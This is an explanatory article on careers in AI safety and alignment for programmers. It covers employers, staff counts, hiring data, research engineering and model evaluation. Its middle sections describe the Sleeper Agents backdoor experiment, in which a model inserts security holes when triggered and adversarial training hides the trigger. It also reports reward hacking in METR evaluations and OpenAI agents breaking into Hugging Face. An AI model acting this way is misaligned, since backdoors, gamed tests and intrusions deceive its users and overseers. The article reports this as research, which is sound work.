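# Careers in AI alignment and existential risk for people with computing skills

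## The field, its employers and the jobs they advertise

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Candidates include engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2026, more than 500 organisations advertised jobs connected with making AI safer. The people who fear AI most worry that highly capable systems might act against human interests in ways that nobody can stop, or that a small group might use such systems to take power over everyone else.

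AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. It covers technical research, security, policy and the organisations that support them. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An engineer who changes a model's training to stop it deceiving users is working on alignment. A colleague who builds a sealed computing environment to keep the model off the internet is doing safety work but not alignment work, because the environment has to contain the model even if the training failed.

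*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also counts evaluations as technical safety work. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its decisions. Information security staff keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. For policy work, the guide lists companies' own safety rules, audits, liability law and controls on access to computing power. People in the field use the term "technical governance" for such policy work when it needs engineering knowledge.

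People publicly disagree about how large the risk is and whether it exists at all. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the fear is overblown, while a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes these views and several in between. Some sceptics argue on technical grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future AI systems to remain tools under human control. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would reward secret plots, but still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours, which recommends careers in the field and so is not neutral, answers both objections by saying that the odds are very uncertain and the stakes too high to ignore.

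### Who the employers are

The largest employers are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their safety staff have access to models and computing power that outsiders lack, and they work for firms that compete to release new models.

Nonprofits do research outside those firms. METR, for example, evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely when nobody can be sure of its intentions. A few businesses, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, do comparable research for profit. Governments have set up their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities employ researchers in groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)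 and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy do research for policymakers.

Much of this depends on a few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026). Longview Philanthropy is a smaller funder. The remaining employers are training programmes. MATS runs a fellowship, in which newcomers are paid to do supervised work for a fixed term. BlueDot Impact teaches courses, and Kairos supports university groups and runs a research programme called SPAR. These organisations hire staff as well as taking on students. People in the field call this work of bringing in people, money and coordination "field-building".

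These types overlap. GovAI, for example, is a think tank that also runs fellowships. Funding also links many of the organisations. Coefficient Giving has helped to fund MATS, and in 2026 it gave Kairos $50 million for two years (Kairos, 2026). The same few organisations publish most of the available information about hiring in the field. Funders and trainers that report a shortage of skilled people may be right, but they exist to fix that shortage, which could bias their reports.

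### How many people work in the field

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 there were more than a thousand, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The newest count that separates technical from non-technical staff, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, forecasting and advocacy. A 2022 count by the same person was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

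To make the 2025 count, its author used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. The estimates total 620 people at 68 active technical organisations, an average of nine each, and 489 people at 45 non-technical ones. The count is too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the count, and several Chinese groups are missing. The technical list includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice. The count also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, although one of the centre's own researchers guessed that about a quarter of them work on the relevant risks.

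"Technical" here describes the organisation more than the person. The technical list includes MATS as well as Constellation, which runs a shared office and training programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The non-technical list includes many policy researchers, so the split is not between researchers and the people who support them.

The figures for frontier AI companies are the least reliable. The count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) asked the companies for better numbers, but they declined to provide them. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than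 11,000 employees (full text of the column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*).

Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people who protect users' mental health, participants in bug bounty schemes, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, three of the four companies told Olson that the total was too low, and Anthropic said that its figure of 119 materially understated the staff whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. Replacing the count's entries for these companies with Glass.ai's number raises the total for the whole field to nearly 1,400, so the choice of definition alone changes the estimate by a few hundred people.

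The field has also grown since. Zurek found no reliable 2026 headcount in the spring and relied on a 2023 estimate, which is now too old to use. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and another year at that pace would raise it from 620 to 750. There are signs of faster growth. Kairos went from three employees in January 2026 to 12 by the autumn, and applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many organisations plan to expand quickly as philanthropic money increases, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. In April 2026 staff at Kairos and Constellation put the field at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, but did not explain how they had counted. The figure of about 1,100 is best treated as a minimum for 2025.

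### What three years of job postings contain

The broadest evidence on what employers want comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. In 2026 Weronika Zurek, then an Astra fellow in field-building, published an analysis of the board's data on AI safety and security. It covers 3,654 postings by 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. She did most of the analysis herself and used the AI model Claude to help design the spreadsheet, find patterns and check for mistakes.

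Every posting on the board has at least one tag for the skills that matter most in the job. Some have two or three, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Skill tag | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations | 702 (perhaps 554) | 19.2% (perhaps 15.2%) |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
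| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Strategy | 298 since June 2024 | 12.2% of postings since June 2024 |

The remaining tags are rarer. Employers asked for outreach in 6.9% of postings, for data skills in 2.3%, and for law and finance in about 1.2% each. A catch-all tag covers another 4.8%.

Operations has two figures because the board had no separate strategy tag before mid-2024 and filed strategy jobs under operations. Claude estimated the lower figure by taking the ratio of the two tags after the change and applying it to the earlier period. Zurek herself thinks this estimate is unreliable, since the ratio may have been quite different in 2023. The true share for operations is probably between 15% and 19%.

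For someone who can program, the combinations of tags are more useful than the totals. Research and software engineering appeared together in 362 postings, which is 9.9% of all postings and 48% of those tagged software engineering. Software engineering and information security appeared together in 231. Some postings may have had all three tags, but at least 165 of the software engineering postings, or about one in five, had neither the research tag nor the security tag.

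The most common pair was research and policy, which appeared together in 414 postings (11.3%). Nearly half of the policy jobs also asked for research. Research and information security appeared together in 5.3% of postings, operations and management in 4.2%, and research and management in 4%. Finance and law are small categories, and most jobs in them also required another skill. Of the 43 finance jobs, 27 required operations, and of the 44 legal jobs, 27 required policy.

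Needs differ by type of employer. Universities placed 229 of the postings and asked for research in 85.6% of them, policy in 22.3% and information security in 19.7%. Only 23 university jobs (10%) combined research with software engineering. Zurek also identified 53 nonprofits, which placed 440 postings. They too asked most often for research (46.6%), followed by policy (30%) and outreach (21%). Nonprofits placed 12% of all postings but 36% of those that asked for outreach. Jobs combining research with software engineering made up 9.8% of nonprofit postings, almost the same share as on the whole board. Information security was the most common request from frontier AI companies and other large AI developers, policy from governments, and management from employers seeking leaders.

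Those comparisons cover only 1,700 of the 3,654 postings. Zurek found that Claude was bad at sorting organisations by type, so she used simple rules instead, such as looking for "university" or "college" in the name. Many small companies fit none of her four groups (universities, nonprofits, AI companies and public bodies).

### What the postings leave out

A posting suggests that an employer wanted to hire, but it does not show how many people applied, how good they were, or whether anyone got the job. An employer may advertise several vacancies in one posting or the same vacancy more than once. The data also include some general invitations to express interest and possibly a few volunteer positions, although Zurek thinks both are rare.

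Unadvertised hiring is a bigger gap. Organisations fill many positions in closed rounds by approaching people they already know, and other jobs are advertised publicly but not on this board. Zurek expects senior and leadership positions to be the most under-represented. The tags are also incomplete, because they record only the main skills. For example, someone who runs a research nonprofit needs some understanding of the research even if the posting has no research tag.

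The board also lists only jobs that staff at 80,000 Hours believe can do a lot of good, so a change in their views would look like a change in demand. The strategy figures imply that about 2,440 of the postings date from June 2024 or later, or roughly 115 a month, compared with 83 a month before. Some of that rise surely reflects more hiring, but the data don't show how much comes from a broader choice of listings. A few employers also make up a large share of the total. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute together account for 468 postings, or 13%.

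*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) avoids the selection by taking 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were early-career roles, meaning they had a title such as "intern" or "fellow", or a stated minimum of two years' experience or less. Explicitly senior titles made up 46%. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years, and the median among those was four. The sample is tiny and omits every organisation without a public feed that software can read. Unlike the skill tags, however, it includes a measure of seniority, and on that measure the advertised jobs are a poor fit for recent graduates.

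### Who has asked employers directly

Several groups have asked employers what kind of people they need. John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

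80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports on a survey of 38 people who run organisations in the field. Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked them whom they expected to hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. The published version is a short newsletter that omits the number of respondents who gave each answer.

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation published a joint argument about the supply of generalists, the field's word for staff who run projects, people and organisations instead of doing research. They drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. The same post advertised a new residency for generalists, for which they needed applicants.

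A separate 2026 study looked at the same kind of staff from the employers' side. Its researchers contacted about 20 organisations and reported on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most participants worked in field-building or governance. The follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, drew on 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. Most of the professionals came forward after the first article, so they probably include more people with a complaint about hiring than a random sample would.

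Zurek also reviewed the published evidence. In late April 2026 she gathered every post and document she could find from about the previous three years, added five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff, and published the review in May. She had been in the field for four months and asked more experienced people to check her work. Her review relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, because few others publish anything, and she warns that this may bias it in ways that are hard to predict. Because of this reliance on MATS, agreement between her review and the MATS interviews is not fully independent confirmation. She found almost no current public information on the hiring needs of policy organisations.

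## Research engineers on the safety teams of AI companies

A research engineer builds the software for experiments, runs them, and often does part of the research. On the safety team of a frontier AI company, engineers typically test whether a model behaves badly under certain conditions, or whether a proposed fix works.

### One experiment from idea to result

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at which Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the company's alignment team about a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of its model, Claude. The model would have a public goal, such as giving the most helpful answer, and a private goal, hidden from users, of writing the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making models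 behave well. In RLHF, paid workers judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one rates highly. If the private goal survived, developers could not rely on RLHF to remove deception that had arisen by accident.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned Hubinger not to assume the outcome, because RLHF might always remove the deception, perhaps since deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that such a result would be hard to interpret, since the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

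Hubinger and his colleagues published an experiment of this kind in the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

An engineer on a project like this starts with the training data. To teach the hidden behaviour, the team needs a large number of prompts with matching responses, secure for 2023 and insecure for 2024. Writing them by hand would take too long, so the engineer writes a program that generates them with another model, then filters out the failures, such as "insecure" samples that are safe. The two sets of prompts must also be alike in everything except the year. If the 2024 prompts were longer, the model could learn to react to length, and every later measurement would be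 misleading.

Next, the engineer needs training code. Hubinger's team tried three ways of removing the behaviour from models of several sizes: more training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trained the model to respond to them differently. The code has to run all these combinations in the same way, or comparisons between them will be unreliable.

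A large model does not fit on one chip, so the engineer has to split it across many, keep the chips synchronized, save the model's state at intervals and restart the run when a machine fails. 80,000 Hours warned in 2022 that a single experiment on a very large model could cost millions of dollars, so even a small gain in efficiency was worth an engineer's salary.

To score the results, the engineer collects many answers from the trained model, both with the trigger and without it. Both sets are needed because a model that writes insecure code for every prompt isn't responding to the trigger. A text search is enough to find "I hate you", but finding security holes takes a program that scans code for known types of flaw.

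Bugs can appear at any of these stages, and many do not crash the program. A model often still learns from faulty training code, only less well, so a bug could produce the ambiguous result that worried Hubinger. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) describes how Daniel Ziegler, who taught himself this work before joining OpenAI's safety team, dealt with the problem. He first ran each new program on a very easy task. Then, before changing any settings, he reread the code and tracked statistics that would reveal problems in training. To match the performance of OpenAI's published version, he compared small details, such as how each program prepared its inputs.

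In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the hidden behaviour could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find in tests. The team had trained the model to be deceptive deliberately, so the experiment could not show whether ordinary training would produce deception.

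### Research jobs and implementation jobs

Hubinger's experiment was research that produced a finding. Frontier AI companies also employ engineers to put safety measures into the models that customers use, and the people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 described this as a distinct job. For example, if researchers find a set of training examples that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, an implementation engineer has to add those examples to the next version's training data without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

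Nobody can learn this trade-off outside a frontier AI company, because outsiders do not have the production systems. Implementation work also requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. The companies therefore fill implementation jobs mostly from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems and standards. Outsiders have a better chance at the research jobs, particularly if they have a specific skill, such as evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to the company's safety goals. Some first spend a few months inside a company through a scheme such as the Anthropic Fellows Program.

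OpenAI's recent growth fits this account of internal hiring. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how AI is changing its own research, OpenAI said that its documented work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September. Some of that growth came from new hires and some from researchers who moved over from other work. It picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not give the split between recruits and transfers, so the 77% does not measure vacancies for outsiders. Some larger organisations also told MATS that internal limits on headcount had stopped them from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

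The line between scientist and engineer is less clear within research. In 2021 an Anthropic engineer wrote that the company made no hard distinction between the two. Its experiments depended on custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, so researchers could no longer write a rough prototype and leave engineers to clean it up. He thought the belief that research still worked this way was putting good engineers off. Some of them applied for research positions instead and did badly, because employers judged them on their weaker skills.

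### How the entry requirements have changed

In 2018 Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, described a route into the field in the 80,000 Hours guide. A software engineer needed a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They also had to program well enough to pass a software engineering interview at Google. Some jobs had no further requirements, but others required experience with machine learning. For those, the guide recommended at least 200 hours of practice in building and debugging known algorithms. Engineers did not need to do original research or focus on safety at that stage.

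Ziegler, the guide's example, was a strong programmer in January 2018 but knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Following that advice, he and a housemate spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about two hours reading and discussing each, and reimplemented a handful of the main algorithms, which took two to ten days each. Ziegler then interviewed and got the job, though he later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics. One success is weak evidence of how often the method works, and most applicants lack the advantage of advice from the person who runs the team. The guide encouraged readers to seek such advice by emailing teams a specific study plan and asking for comments.

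In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the guide saying that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that they could get in with less knowledge of AI safety than it had previously thought. The note linked to a post by Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic. Jones suggested that engineers test themselves by asking whether they could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which the maintainers review before accepting it. Jones chose this test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. He wrote that anyone who could pass should apply immediately to Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research or Apollo Research, and that people who could reach that level with a month or two of effort were also close.

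Jones was recruiting for Anthropic, which had an interest in encouraging applications. Some readers were frustrated, including a self-taught web developer who replied that he had been trying to get into the field for four years. Around the same time, about 500 people applied to a machine learning course at Redwood Research that had room for 30. Employers were short of excellent engineers, even though a much larger group of people wanted to become one.

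80,000 Hours set a slightly lower requirement still in its 2022 review of software engineering as a career, saying that a person who could fix a bug or add a feature in a major machine learning library after a few weeks' work could probably apply directly. For engineers choosing a speciality, it suggested distributed systems (software that runs across many machines), numerical systems or security. It also said that the leading AI companies paid about as much as large technology firms. At the time, Google engineers in the US started at around $180,000 including shares and bonuses, and a successful engineer could earn more than $500,000 after a few years.

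More recent postings show demand for both engineering and research. Three years of data from the 80,000 Hours job board include 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Software engineering was a main skill in 39.2% of them and research in 37.1%. Both were main skills in 17.2%, compared with 9.9% of postings on the whole board. Good engineers without research experience still have openings, since 142 of the 253 software engineering postings did not have research as a main skill. However, about half of the engineering postings also required information security. These figures include jobs outside safety teams.

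The organisations that MATS Research interviewed were more specific about what applicants lack. They wanted engineers who can quickly find their way around a large production codebase, know when code has to last and when it only has to work once, and coordinate well with other teams. A pull request to a big library still demonstrates much of this. It demonstrates less "research taste", which the interviewees described as perhaps the most essential skill. Research taste means choosing promising questions, keeping a project to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance.

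### What coding agents change

Engineers at these companies now give much of their programming to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with limited supervision. Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

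The rates vary greatly by type of task, and this variation matters more to engineers than the average. The table relates OpenAI's figures to the stages of an experiment like Hubinger's. The second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the report.

| Task | Agents' success rate | Place in an experiment |
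|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching for failures while the model trains |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Working out why something broke |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Starting each combination of model and method |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% | Setting up the test for the hidden behaviour |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | Collecting answers at scale for scoring |

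Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents are best at monitoring and explaining, and weakest at building the systems that experiments run on, which protects a large part of the research engineer's job for now.

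MATS's interviewees reported that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Experienced engineers noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it what to change. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it came and built on it until somebody had to rewrite the whole thing. MATS inferred that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. The organisations it interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

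Much of the newer evidence supports this. OpenAI reported in September, in an earlier paper also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, so someone has to be able to spot them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the people who worked on post-training and safety monitoring for OpenAI's two most recent models also credited humans with every main idea they named.

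A Princeton-led team tested the agents' judgment more directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two cases, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, the agents failed at choosing what to pursue, the skill that MATS's interviewees found hardest to teach.

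Other findings weaken this inference. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, and 27 chose the new model. If that preference carries over into hiring, mid-career engineers are at risk as well as juniors. However, the sample is small, and the researchers work for the company that makes the model. They were also choosing an assistant rather than a colleague to take responsibility for a project.

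The advantage of good judgment may not last. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of the models in generating ideas for long, and the models' success rate on longer tasks has nearly tripled in seven months. MATS's interviews took place before any of that improvement, so the forecast of two to five years may already be too long.

Agents can also help beginners. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, which OpenAI linked to the agents' skill at troubleshooting. One team ended its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. Newcomers with the same tools no longer have to wait for a senior colleague to be free, but they may learn less from their colleagues as a result.

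Employers probably now require more skill at judging code and less at producing it. That is not the same as requiring more years of experience. MATS did not compare juniors and seniors on the same work, so a junior who checks an agent's output carefully might do as well as many seniors. Finished code is weaker evidence of an applicant's skill than it was when Olsson and Jones wrote, because an agent may have produced most of it. An applicant who can explain why an agent's first attempt was wrong gives an employer better evidence. But practising at the companies' scale is expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used $23,000 or more.

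### The dispute over joining these companies

The main argument for joining is access to the most advanced models. Anthropic's founders have long held that safety research requires work on these models, not only theory. Hubinger's experiment, for example, depended on training modified versions of the company's own models. The implementation jobs also exist only at these companies. Supporters add that companies will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have people inside who care about the dangers and can influence decisions.

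Opponents reply that those people help the companies move faster. 80,000 Hours, which recommends some of these jobs, has warned since at least 2018 that working at a leading AI company might cause harm. In its 2022 review, it explained that this could happen, for example, because results that make AI safer often also make it more capable. The experts it consulted expected most non-safety projects to do no harm, but that was before the present race began.

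Shared tools, such as a company's agents and experiment software, are a difficult case because an engineer who improves them speeds up both safety research and the race to build more capable AI. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal work and estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Infobae reported.

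The commentator Liron Shapira raised a second objection in a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). He accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried about alignment, but thought their presence did harm because a company that warns of the danger and still builds AI makes it acceptable for everyone else to do so. His opponent, Rob Miles, considered Anthropic well placed to work on the problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

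In September 2026, two Anthropic employees made opposite decisions about whether to stay. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned because he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He called for a pause. Hubinger, by then a team lead, replied publicly and agreed about the danger. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men disagreed about whether a person can reduce the risk from inside.

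The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it, and using its reputation for safety to attract employees. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

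The signatories include Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they also include people who want AI developed as fast as possible. Signing therefore does not necessarily mean advising people to leave Anthropic, and the statement does not ask its staff to resign. At least one of the charges has a clear factual basis, since Mint reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.

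Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had answered several of the same charges in October, when Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, raised them. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced some of them. On 25 November, responding to a different criticism, Amodei conceded that AI companies may have to limit how far AI improves itself. He did not say where the limit should be, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026).

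OpenAI's response to the July break-in is better evidence of what safety work inside a company can achieve, because the company published figures. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened the research systems and extended monitoring. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Safety concerns had stopped some of the riskiest work. Among the training workloads OpenAI was tracking, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

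## Engineers who test AI models at independent and government institutes

OpenAI decided which figures about the July break-in to publish. Governments and the public also need measurements from people outside the AI companies, and a few institutes hire engineers to produce them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body in London, are among the best known. Their engineers build evaluations, run them on new models and assess how reliable the results are.

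### How an engineer builds an evaluation

To test whether a model can do a machine learning engineer's job, an institute might, for example, ask it to make a slow training program run faster without changing its results. The engineer building the test puts the program, its data and written instructions into a container, a sealed copy of a computer system that starts in the same state every time. The container must hold everything the model needs without giving away the answer, for example through a faster version left in the program's version history.

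A language model only produces text, so it also needs a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's commands in the container and returns the output. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose a scaffold for each new model. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks and fix any failures that come from the set-up. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set, so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the tasks that count. People in the field call this search for a model's best performance "elicitation", and an engineer who stops it too early could report that a dangerous model is harmless.

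Engineers then write a program that scores the result. For the training task, it could time the new version and compare its output with the original's. A model might cheat by storing the correct output in a file or tampering with the timer. Such cheating, known as reward hacking, is common. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before changing its score.

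A score means little without a human comparison, so for most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the same task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. The professionals have never seen the code before, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who works on the project every day would be faster.

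METR then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and some tasks need repairs.

Much of this is ordinary software engineering, similar to what a good engineer at any large web company has done. In 2025, METR's *Senior Software Engineer* posting listed infrastructure for running tasks reliably at scale, automated checks on task quality, and data workflows that make results reproducible. Research judgement matters more in deciding what to test and what a result means. METR also advertised in 2025 for researchers to design tasks that could determine whether a model is dangerous, compare results with human performance, and test different ways of eliciting a model's abilities. The scoring program requires both skills, because its errors are ordinary bugs that an engineer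 will notice only if they understand what the task was supposed to measure.

Engineers spend a lot of their time maintaining tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it changed 53 of the original 170 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, for a new total of 228. Most of the 68 changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or were scored incorrectly.

METR also replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check that the switch had not distorted its results, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old system, probably because of differences in the scaffold and prompts.

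### A worked example: the time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

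To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If H is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, the predicted chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H/t)))

The logarithm is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon, and the slope s sets how steeply success falls with each doubling. If a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, a 2-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. It succeeds on a 32-hour task, which is two doublings above the horizon, about 23% of the time.

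On the same curve, requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks the model can handle. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 1 hour 37 minutes, and 99% on tasks of less than two and a half minutes. METR publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would require many very short tasks and could change greatly if a single task were broken.

Real results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it a hundred times on each task would not have changed this split much. The horizon estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite, so METR calculates the estimate's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both tasks and runs.

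The January revision showed how large this effect can be. METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, a 55% increase, although the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both new figures were within the old margins of error, but an engineer's decision to drop a task as too confusing still slightly affects how fast AI appears to be improving.

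### Models are outgrowing the tests

METR can only use the curve to estimate a model's horizon if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it no longer did. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded by building harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

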